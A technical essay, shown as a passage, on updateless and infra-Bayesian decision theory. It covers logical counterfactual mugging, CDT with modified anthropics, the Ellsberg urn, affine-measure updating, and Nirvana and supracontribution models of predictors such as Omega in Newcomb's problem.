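In the original counterfactual mugging, the coin could have landed the other way. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, asking for the $100 if the digit is odd and offering the $10,000 prize if it is even. An agent that hasn't calculated anything should think odd and even equally likely, so paying is still worth $4,950 on average. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which the digit is even.

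Dai's formula doesn't settle whether the agent should still pay. It rules out updating on observations but not on calculations, and M includes whatever mathematics the agent knows. The agent will therefore pay if it evaluates M before computing the digit, and refuse otherwise.

Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes thinking longer as a kind of updating. A logically updateless agent would choose its policy as though it had not yet done the calculation. But finding the best policy also takes calculation, so the agent has to do some.

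Demski's 2017 post proposes a compromise that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. To act at stage n, the agent first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n), and uses the probabilities from that stage to select the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes Pₙ, the inductor's probabilities at stage n, as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor on to stage n and takes the action the selected policy returns. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded to the nearest whole number, the agent uses the probabilities from stage 20 to select its policy for stage 1,000,000.

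If the digit of π is too hard to compute by stage 20, the agent still assigns "even" a probability of about one half at that stage. It therefore selects a policy of paying, and it still pays if it has worked out the digit by stage 1,000,000.

The same method works against a predictor with less computing power than the agent. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can run the inductor only to stage 1,000. An agent that chose its action at stage 1,000,000 could calculate exactly what the predictor did, and would take both boxes. The predictor would learn to expect this and leave the opaque box empty. If the agent instead selects its policy at stage 20, the predictor can reproduce that stage and foresee the selection, so the agent does best to select one-boxing.

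All this depends on f. If f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the digit when it selects its policy, and it refuses to pay. If f(n) is too early, its beliefs are close to arbitrary, since logical induction guarantees almost nothing about short runs. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay on easier digits, but it also makes the agent take crazier possibilities seriously and delays when its policies become sensible. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and gives no principle for choosing f.

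Years later, Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), could decide how to use stage f(n). Soto replied that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much too soon, but leave more of the decision to the stage with the least information. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because the agent would have to know in advance which facts it wanted to update on. If so, choosing f is as much a matter of judgement as choosing a prior.

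Other agents make it even harder to decide how early an agent should commit. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who commits to going straight before the other decides can force the other to swerve. If both drivers reason this way, each wants to commit first, which means committing after less thought. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision", and Dai lists it as another unsolved problem.

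### Can a causal agent reach the same policy?

Logical counterfactuals would matter less if ordinary causal reasoning led to the same policies. Neal argued that CDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem to an agent that might be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea extends. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box if the agent is simulated, and forgoes $1,000 if the agent is real. An agent that thinks these are equally likely therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by one-boxing.

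The calculation is more complicated for an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 under the prior, and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent could be in three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Under a rule called Generalised Thirding, the agent gives each position a probability proportional to the expected number of instances of itself there, so each gets one third. By causal reasoning, one-boxing is then better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

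This figure matches the comparison by the prior. There is one instance of the agent after heads and there are two after tails, an average of 1.5. Multiplying $332,667 by 1.5 gives about $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000. Generalised Thirding makes an action's causal advantage proportional to its advantage under the prior, so the two calculations favour the same choice.

To generalise this, Cooper and colleagues use a dependence function F, which takes the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action and returns the probabilities for whatever depends on it. In their main example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to stop her remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and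 0 if only she cooperates. When Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

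In this theory, a CDT agent can settle on a policy if it expects to follow that policy and sees no gain in acting differently. Dorothea can settle on cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. By the prior, cooperating with probability about 0.88 is the best policy available, worth about 2.19, and cooperating with probability about 0.36 is the worst, worth about 1.68. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08.

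Cooper and colleagues show that a simulation model exists exactly when F can be written as a polynomial without negative coefficients. If F is only differentiable, they construct beliefs that match it near the policy the agent expects to follow. In both cases, CDT allows the policies at which prior expected utility does not slope upward towards any action. The best policy always meets this condition, but so does an interior local minimum such as 0.36. Causal reasoning can therefore support the best policy once the agent expects to follow it, but may not lead the agent to it.

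The method fails if F jumps. For example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance that the agent will drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1, abstaining 0, and drinking poison −100, so the best policy is never to drink. An agent that expects to abstain will conclude that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will abstain anyway. It therefore prefers to drink, and cannot settle on the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that different beliefs about the agent's position won't help, as long as the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that exists and none to situations that never arise.

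The real and simulated agents must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in the box that a simulation of the agent did not take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. If the agent and the simulation flip separate coins to choose a box, buying one earns $0.50 on average. If their coins always match, the agent gets the empty box whenever it buys, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3, so buying one seems to earn $0.50 on average.

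Where the method works, the agent never has to suppose a contradiction, because a simulated agent affects the prediction through ordinary causation. But Cooper and colleagues give the agent F from the start. F specifies how the predictor would respond to policies the agent won't adopt, and they don't ask how the agent could learn this.

People who present Newcomb's problem often add that Omega has played the game for years and has never been wrong. Demski thinks such backstories matter more than they seem to, because they explain how an agent could have learned what Omega does. UDT includes no step in which the agent learns this. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* also argues that UDT1.1 is ill-defined if the environment fully simulates the agent, because the environment must then be bigger than the agent.

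One response, which Demski considered in 2019, is to stop relying on a fixed prior and instead specify what a learning agent should eventually get right, including the problems that led to UDT. Anyone who offers a formal replacement for UDT therefore has to explain where the agent's model of the predictor comes from and how the agent could learn it. This is difficult in counterfactual mugging because the agent sees only one outcome of each coin toss, but must learn how its answer after that outcome affects what Omega does after the other.

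## How does a worst-case reasoner revise its beliefs without contradicting its earlier plans?

A Bayesian agent learns by shifting probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted its observations. The usual proofs that this works assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. This assumption is hard to defend when the world contains something that predicts the agent.

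### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Suppose the world consists of two bits, and an agent gives positive probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the world is 11, the agent sees that the first bit is 1 and becomes certain that the second is 0. When it then sees that the second bit is 1, it can't update by Bayes' rule, because that would require dividing by zero.

Adding the missing hypothesis solves the problem in a world this small, but not in one that can run the agent's own calculations. Whatever prior the agent has over infinite sequences of bits, such a world can compute the probability that the prior gives to the next bit being 1, then output 1 if that probability is below one half and 0 otherwise. The agent then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the first 20 bits together a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. The prior therefore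 can't give the whole sequence a probability of one in a million, because the first 20 bits must be at least as probable as the whole sequence. The same argument with more bits rules out any other positive probability, so the true sequence cannot be among the hypotheses.

An agent can store a short description of a world that includes it, just as some programs print their own source code. But predicting the world also takes computation, and this world always computes one step more than the agent does. The same problem arises without a predictor whenever the world is too complicated for the agent to simulate.

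### Hypotheses that leave something open

In infra-Bayesianism, the agent needs only a hypothesis that correctly describes some property of the world, not a true and complete description of it. For example, one hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution with this property, whatever the distribution implies about the even-numbered bits. The true distribution is therefore still in the set even if the even-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to compute.

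The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in its credal set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinions. The committee may agree only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6.

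Without a single distribution, the agent cannot simply maximise expected utility. Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule, which gives each policy the lowest expected utility it has under any member of the set:

V(π) = min E_P[U], with the minimum over all P in C(π).

Here C(π) is the set of distributions over histories that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows π, and U is utility. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest V(π). If the true distribution is in C(π), the agent's expected utility is at least V(π), a guarantee it would not have if it judged policies by their best case.

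A credal set has to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures never changes V, because a mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the members being mixed, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

The agent judges a policy by its worst expected value across the credal set, not by its worst possible outcome. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, its credal set has one member, so it values a bet on the coin at the ordinary expected value. The agent can also have an ordinary prior over several credal sets, and it then averages their worst-case values using that prior. Suppose it gives 95% to a hypothesis about how a slot machine pays out, and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, including a fatal meteor strike. If the worst-case value under the second hypothesis is 0 whatever the agent does, that hypothesis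 adds nothing to any policy's value, so the agent's choice depends only on the slot-machine hypothesis.

A pessimistic hypothesis affects behaviour only if some action improves its worst case. If a precaution raises the worst case by 0.2 under the 5% hypothesis but lowers it by 0.01 under the 95% hypothesis, the net gain is 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the agent takes it. If the precaution lowered the second value by 0.02 instead, the agent wouldn't take it. The agent's caution therefore depends on its prior over hypotheses as well as on the maximin rule.

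### Regret and learning

In ordinary learning theory, the regret of a policy is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy for the true environment and that of the policy itself. When a hypothesis H is a set of distributions, the corresponding definition compares guarantees:

Regret(π, H) = max V_H(π′) − V_H(π), with the maximum over all policies π′.

An agent learns a family of hypotheses if its regret on each one approaches zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which gives more weight to the distant future. Its utility is (1 − γ) Σₙ γⁿ rₙ, where rₙ is the reward at step n.

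For example, an agent guesses 10,000 coin tosses and scores 1 for each correct guess. Under one hypothesis, the chance of heads is always at least 0.7. Under the other, it is always at most 0.3. Within these limits, the chance can change from toss to toss in any way, including ways the agent could never compute. If the agent knew which hypothesis held, it could guarantee an average score of 0.7. Since it doesn't know, it can guess heads for the first 100 tosses and then guess whichever side came up more often. If the coin favours tails, the worst case is that the first 100 tosses are all tails. The agent then scores nothing on tosses that should have guaranteed it 70 points, so its average regret is about 0.007. With more tosses, it could use a longer trial period and bring its regret under both hypotheses as close to zero as it liked.

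If the adversary could set each coin freely, it could make every guess wrong. All policies would then guarantee zero and have zero regret, so there would be nothing to learn.

Not every family of hypotheses is learnable. If the left door is fatal under one hypothesis and the right door is fatal under another, an agent that must go through one door cannot have low regret under both hypotheses. But if some way of choosing policies learns a countable family, so does choosing the policy with the best worst-case value under a prior that gives every member positive weight. Bayesian learning has the same property, except that it requires the truth to coincide with one of the hypotheses, whereas here the truth only has to fall within one.

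### An urn that reverses a plan

So far the agent has chosen a whole policy in advance. If it instead updates its credal set, the standard method is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. A variant of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem shows how this can make the agent contradict its earlier plans.

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives y and the game ends. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

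Let β be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red is 1/3 and that of yellow is 2/3 − β. Before the draw, the two plans have the expected values

bet on red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β)y

bet on black: β + (2/3 − β)y.

Suppose yellow pays 1. The plan to bet on red is then worth 1 − β, which falls to 1/3 if the urn contains no yellow balls. The plan to bet on black pays off if the ball is black or yellow. Exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, so this plan is worth 2/3 however many of them are yellow. The agent should therefore plan to bet on black.

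It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + β), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red now guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on black guarantees none, so the agent bets on red, which contradicts its plan.

If yellow pays nothing, the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3 and the plan to bet on black guarantees 0, so red is better. Updating each distribution separately also recommends red, but only because it recommends red whatever yellow pays. The best plan depends on that payoff. If yellow pays y, where y is between 0 and 1, betting on black guarantees 2y/3 and betting on red still guarantees 1/3, so black is better when y is above 1/2.

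An agent that updates in this way has a reason to restrict its own later choices. When yellow pays 1, it expects a guarantee of 2/3 if it is forced to bet on black and only 1/3 if it can choose, so it would pay up to 1/3 to be forced. This conflict comes from combining the maximin rule with separate updating. It arises without a predictor, whereas agents in the predictor problems wanted to bind themselves because someone was predicting them.

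Updating each distribution separately discards two pieces of information. The first is how strongly each distribution predicted the observation. "Not yellow" was certain if the urn had no yellow balls, but had a probability of only 1/3 if it had no black balls. The second is what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. That payoff made black a safe bet, because a yellow ball would replace each missing black one and pay the same amount.

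### Carrying the excluded branch along

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a remedy in 2020, in the series of posts that Kosoy later discussed on AXRP. They replace each probability distribution with an affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write this as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor that need not be 1, and b is a number called the offset. If f is the payoff in each possible history, the affine measure gives it the value

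λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The agent still judges a policy by the lowest value that any member of its set assigns to that policy. Before the agent observes anything, it can set λ to 1 and b to 0 for every member, which makes the set an ordinary credal set.

Let L equal 1 in histories that fit the observation and 0 in all others, and let g be the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in each history. The update changes each affine measure as follows:

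(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The first part keeps the probability of the histories that remain possible, without scaling it back up to 1. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 1/3 therefore keeps a total weight of 1/3. The second part adds the expected payoff from the excluded histories to the offset.

In the urn, observing "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and β on black, with an offset of (2/3 − β)y. The agent only has to track the two extreme urns, because the update is linear and every other urn therefore remains a mixture of these two, which can never be worse than both. Aryal and colleagues use this in their computer implementation, which stores only the corners of each set.

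| Urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls, yellow pays 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls, yellow pays 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No black balls, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No yellow balls, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When yellow pays 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 in the worst case and a bet on black is worth 2/3, so the agent bets on black. When yellow pays nothing, a bet on red is worth 1/3 in the worst case and a bet on black is worth 0, so it bets on red. These are the values the plans had before the draw.

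The update needs the offsets as well as the weights. Without the offsets, a distribution that gave the observation a low probability would give every bet a low value, because it keeps little weight. The adversary would then prefer the distributions that the evidence counts against. When yellow pays 1, the offset prevents this by adding the expected payoff from the yellow balls to the value of the urn without black balls.

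### Why the updated agent keeps to its plan

The urn illustrates a general theorem. Suppose an agent with policy π observes h and considers replacing what π prescribes after h with another continuation. Then the updated agent prefers the new continuation exactly when the change would have raised the worst-case value of the whole policy under the original beliefs. If the updated agent is indifferent, the original agent was too. The theorem holds as long as the updated beliefs include the payoffs of π on the branches that h excludes.

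The proof rests on a decomposition of the prior value. Suppose the agent's plan for every branch other than h is fixed. Let the floor be the worst-case value of the whole plan, by the original beliefs, if everything after h paid 0. Let the stake be the amount by which that worst-case value would rise if everything after h paid 1 instead. (In problems where the agent's later actions affect the set of distributions, one takes the continuation that makes this rise largest.) Then

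prior value of the plan = floor + stake × updated value of the continuation.

For each distribution in the original set, the expected payoff of the whole plan is the part earned after h plus the part earned elsewhere. The update keeps the first part in the weights and puts the second in the offset, so their sum doesn't change, and neither does the minimum over the set. The only remaining step is to subtract the floor and divide by the stake, so that a payoff of 0 everywhere after h has an updated value of 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere after h has an updated value of 1.

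The floor and the stake do not depend on which continuation the agent chooses, so when the stake is positive, a continuation with a higher updated value gives the whole plan a higher prior value. If the stake is zero, nothing the agent does after h affects the guarantee, and the update is undefined.

In the urn example, the floor is always 0, because there might be no yellow balls. Appel and Kosoy use an example where the floor isn't always 0. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails.

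| Plan if the coin lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" in both cases. The coin then lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so an agent that updates each separately learns nothing about which one it is in. Either answer might earn 1 or 0, so the agent is indifferent. But the offset from the branch where the coin lands tails is 0.5 in the first environment and only 0.25 in the second. A wrong answer therefore leaves a lower total in the second environment, where "tails" is right. The floor is 0.25 and the stake is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The updated value is 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails". The decomposition then gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for "heads" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "tails", which match the worst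 cases in the table.

If the set contains a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The floor is then the expected payoff from the excluded branches, which is the same whatever the agent does after h, and the stake is the probability of h. Subtracting the floor from the overall expected payoff and dividing by the stake gives the ordinary conditional expectation. This is why a Bayesian can ignore excluded branches in ordinary problems. When the set contains several distributions, payoffs on those branches affect which distribution is worst, and so can change which action is best.

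When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it updates by multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by its stake, where a Bayesian would multiply by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. A hypothesis under which nothing matters any more has a stake of zero and drops out. Unlike probabilities, the stakes of the possible observations need not add up to 1. If the excluded branch pays nothing, the stake of an observation is its lowest probability in the set, which in the urn is 1/3 for "not yellow" and 0 for "yellow".

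### Answers from economics

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already studied a family of update rules for this problem in 1993, and Kosoy has acknowledged that the infra-Bayesian rule is equivalent to one of theirs. Pires explains that to compare two acts after an event E, the agent imagines that both would have had the same consequence h if E hadn't happened, and applies its original preferences to the two completed acts.

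For an expected utility maximiser, the choice of h makes no difference. This follows from the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same consequences outside E, those consequences shouldn't affect which act is better. The maximin rule violates this principle. In the urn, raising the payoff for yellow from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to both plans' expected payoffs under any given distribution, but it reverses which plan has the better worst case.

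An agent that updates this way must therefore choose h. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize. As Pires puts it, the agent then behaves as if it were disappointed that E occurred, which suits a pessimist. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that this choice is equivalent to maximum likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them. In the urn, "not yellow" is most likely under the distribution with no yellow balls. Red then has a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3, so the agent bets on black.

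| Rule | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan before the draw | black | red |
| Update every distribution separately | red | red |
| Maximum likelihood | black | black |
| Infra-Bayesian update | black | red |

Maximum likelihood is right when yellow pays 1, because the rule assumes that h is the best prize in the game, which is also 1. When yellow pays nothing, the rule gives up a guarantee of 1/3 for a bet that guarantees nothing. It does not help in the coin example, because both environments gave heads the same probability. The infra-Bayesian rule matches the best plan in every case because it sets h to what the agent's own plan would have earned.

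Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes instead that an agent who receives new information should give up the conditional beliefs it is least confident in and keep the others. Separate updating and maximum likelihood are special cases of this rule, but Hill argues that both of them handle complete ignorance badly. For instance, suppose an agent's set contains every possible distribution over a sequence of draws. If it updates each one separately, even after a thousand red balls in a row it will still consider every probability of red possible for the next draw. Hill's rule uses degrees of confidence to avoid this.

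The infra-Bayesian update doesn't solve this problem by itself. The agent learns because it has a prior over narrower hypotheses, such as those about the biased coins. If its only hypothesis allowed everything, it would learn no more than an agent that updated separately. Hill mainly asks what an agent should believe after a surprise, whereas Appel and Kosoy want a later choice to serve a guarantee the agent set out to achieve. One can want both, but the urn example shows that an update that ignores the payoff for yellow cannot always deliver the guarantee.

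Kosoy claims originality mostly for combining imprecise probability with the theory of learning from rewards. Economists usually study one or two stages of choice, but a learning agent may face an unlimited number. If it had to return to its original beliefs at every step, it would have more and more to reconsider. With affine measures, the agent can update on one observation at a time and get the same result as updating on all of them together.

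### An update that behaves like no update

Unlike a UDT agent, a worst-case agent conditions on what it sees, but its offsets preserve everything about the other branches that could affect its choice. It therefore acts as if it had picked the best policy at the outset and followed it.

As a result, two agents with the same credal set can make the same observation and end up with different beliefs, only because one would have received 1 for a yellow ball and the other nothing. When yellow pays nothing, the updated value is 1 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, as if every ball in the urn were red, but the agent has no evidence of that. Its updated beliefs describe what it can still guarantee, and they cannot be separated from its utility function or from its plans for situations that didn't arise.

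To update, the agent therefore needs to know what it would have done on every excluded branch and how well it would have fared. In the urn example this is a single number, but in a realistic problem it could be as hard to work out as the best policy. Appel and Kosoy treat full knowledge of these plans as a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

One can also ask, as with counterfactual mugging, why an agent that has seen the coin land heads should care how its plan would have done on tails. Kosoy compares this to asking why a Bayesian's beliefs today should follow from yesterday's prior. Learning guarantees are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them has to remain consistent with that prior. Kosoy allows for exceptions when the later self reasons better than the earlier one, for example by having done more calculation. The argument from learning guarantees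 is a good reason to use the rule in a learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that someone who cares only about the branch they are on is making a mistake. The rule also leaves the agent as exposed to a bad prior as Demski's updateless agent was to Lizard World.

Dynamic consistency also doesn't ensure that the original plan is the one UDT would choose. Suppose a worst-case agent faces counterfactual mugging, and its credal set contains two distributions, one in which Omega has predicted that it will pay and one in which Omega has predicted that it will refuse. Under the first, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $5,000. Under the second, paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $0. The worst case is −$50 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent plans to refuse, and its update preserves this plan after the coin lands heads. Paying has the lower worst case because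 the adversary can combine a policy of paying with a prediction of refusal, which a reliable Omega would never make about an agent that pays. For the worst-case agent to pay, its hypothesis has to make such mispredictions unattractive to the adversary.

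## How can a predictor be described as a worst-case problem?

The worst-case agent refused to pay in counterfactual mugging because the adversary could mispredict it. An ordinary hypothesis in learning theory can't rule this out by requiring the prediction to equal the agent's policy, because it describes an environment that receives the agent's actions one at a time and returns observations. The environment never receives the policy, which includes what the agent would do in situations that don't arise.

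Appel and Kosoy avoided this problem in 2020. They let the adversary choose the prediction, but reward the agent so highly for proving that prediction wrong that the adversary has to predict correctly.

### One environment for each prediction

Suppose we know how the predictor's world works. Given the history h, the latest action a and the agent's policy π, the next observation is o with probability P(o | h, a, π). The construction then has four steps:

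1. List every policy the agent could follow. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. For each policy π′ on the list, write π′ in place of π and keep it fixed. This gives an ordinary environment, P(o | h, a, π′), in which the predictor expects π′ whatever the agent's real policy is.
3. Leave open which of these environments is real. The agent gives them no probabilities, and the adversary chooses among them.
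4. If the agent ever takes an action that π′ doesn't prescribe, end the history and send the agent to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with infinite reward.

The agent then applies the maximin rule as usual. In Newcomb's problem it compares these values:

| Policy | Omega expects one-boxing | Omega expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

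The adversary picks the environment where Omega correctly predicts the agent's choice, because the other environment is infinitely good for the agent. One-boxing then has the better worst case, so the agent one-boxes. Without step 4, the worst case would be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes.

The prediction is fixed within each environment, but the agent's policy still matters because it determines which environment is worst. The agent also doesn't have to work out what Omega will predict, which could mean simulating a predictor that is simulating the agent. The list of environments has one entry for each policy, so it may be enormous, but it can be described briefly as the predictor's rule with some policy filled in.

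An agent would not need these environments if it stored, for each policy, the set of distributions over histories that might follow. Appel and Kosoy proved that this direct description reproduces UDT exactly when there is a single known rule P(o | h, a, π). If there are several candidate rules, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across them. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows an Omega that fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but excludes one that fills it only if it expects the agent to one-box forever.

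Environments are still worth using because learning algorithms are designed for them. An agent can test an environment by acting and seeing how it responds, whereas a list of what would follow from each policy is the kind of knowledge that UDT assumes without explaining. However, rewriting some problems as environments changes them.

### How good does Nirvana have to be?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays when Omega expects refusal contradicts the prediction only if the coin lands heads. It therefore reaches Nirvana, worth N dollars, with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets nothing.

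| Policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $4,950 | 0.5 × N |
| Refuse when asked | 0.5 × N + $5,000 | $0 |

If N is infinite, the adversary predicts correctly against both policies. Paying is then worth $4,950 and refusing $0, the same values as under the prior, so the agent pays. A finite N is also enough if 0.5 × N is at least $4,950, or N is at least $9,900, because the adversary then has no reason to mispredict an agent that pays. Nirvana would therefore only need to be as good as the $10,000 prize.

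If the Nirvana reward N is finite, the agent needs a large enough chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong, whereas any chance above zero is enough if N is infinite. Both versions fail if the chance is zero, as it is with some perfect predictors. Appel and Kosoy used an infinite reward in 2020 because it covers more problems, although they expected a finite one to make the mathematics cleaner.

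Infinite reward also causes trouble when an agent randomises. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between one box and two. Whichever choice Omega expects, the agent has a 50% chance of making the other, so the coin toss has infinite expected value in both environments and would look better than one-boxing, which is worth only $1,000,000.

Appel and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomise has to use a device in the environment, such as a random number generator. Using the device is an action, which Omega can predict like any other. The agent also needn't assume the device works, because the hypothesis can allow for a biased generator or one whose output somebody else can read.

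### Mispredictions as missing probability

Brittany Gelb's 2025 version has no Nirvana outcome. If the agent acts against the prediction, that branch is contradictory and its probability disappears.

This requires a contribution, which is more general than a probability distribution. A contribution θ on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome x a number θ(x) between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to at most 1. The shortfall, 1 − Σₓ θ(x), is the probability of a contradiction. For example, if the agent contradicts the prediction when a fair coin lands heads, the contribution gives a total of 0.5 to the outcomes with tails and 0 to every outcome with heads.

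A supracontribution Θ is a set of contributions with four properties:

- It contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome 0.
- It is closed, so it includes the limit of any converging sequence of its members.
- It is convex, as a credal set is.
- It is downward closed. If θ is a member, so is any contribution that gives no outcome more than θ does.

Gelb works with losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities, so the adversary maximises and the agent tries to keep the maximum low. The expected loss under a supracontribution is

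E_Θ[L] = max Σₓ θ(x) · L(x), with the maximum over all θ in Θ.

Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, as good as the best real outcome. In effect, Gelb's version has a finite Nirvana. As with credal sets, including mixtures doesn't change the worst case. Including smaller contributions doesn't change it either, because losses are never negative. The maximum can therefore be found by checking only the contributions that generate the set.

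Gelb calls this theory "fuzzy" because a distribution can partly belong to a supracontribution. Its degree of membership is the largest number p, up to 1, for which p times the distribution is in the set. Suppose there are two outcomes, and the set contains every contribution that gives at most 0.3 to the first and at most 0.5 to the second. The distribution (0.5, 0.5) then belongs to degree 0.6, because multiplying it by 0.6 gives (0.3, 0.3), and multiplying it by anything larger would give the first outcome more than 0.3.

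If the true distribution belongs to a supracontribution Θ to degree p, the expected loss under that distribution is at most E_Θ[L] / p. This guarantee weakens gradually as p falls, whereas a credal set gives the agent a guarantee only if the set contains the true distribution.

### Three rules for what happens next

Gelb builds these sets into a model of repeated play called a fuzzy supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in which an agent's actions change a state that it can only partly observe. In Gelb's model, the state consists of the policy Omega has predicted and the observations so far in the current episode. The agent sees the observations but not the prediction.

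At the start of each episode, the adversary may choose any policy as the prediction. After that, there are three cases:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The episode is still going, and the action agrees with the predicted policy | The prediction stays the same, and the next observation has the probabilities that the original problem gives it under that prediction |
| The episode is still going, and the action disagrees with the predicted policy | Only the zero contribution remains, so this branch loses all its probability |
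| The episode is over | The adversary may choose any prediction for the next episode |

Write π′ for the predicted policy, o for the observations so far and ν(π′, o) for the distribution that the original problem gives for the next observation. The transition rule T is then

```
T((π′, o), a) = ν(π′, o) and everything below it    if a = π′(o)
                {0}                                 if a ≠ π′(o)
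                every possible prediction           if the episode is over
```

where the first line carries π′ along unchanged. A plan for the adversary, which Gelb calls a copolicy, picks one contribution from the set that T returns at each step. The agent's policy and the copolicy together produce a contribution over complete histories, and the worst copolicy determines the policy's expected loss.

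### Newcomb's problem

Gelb gives the million a loss of 0 and the $1,000 a loss of 1. If the agent one-boxes and Omega expects it to, the agent gets the million and the loss is 0. If Omega expects two-boxing, one-boxing contradicts the prediction, so the branch's probability falls to 0 and the expected loss is again 0. The worst case for one-boxing is therefore 0.

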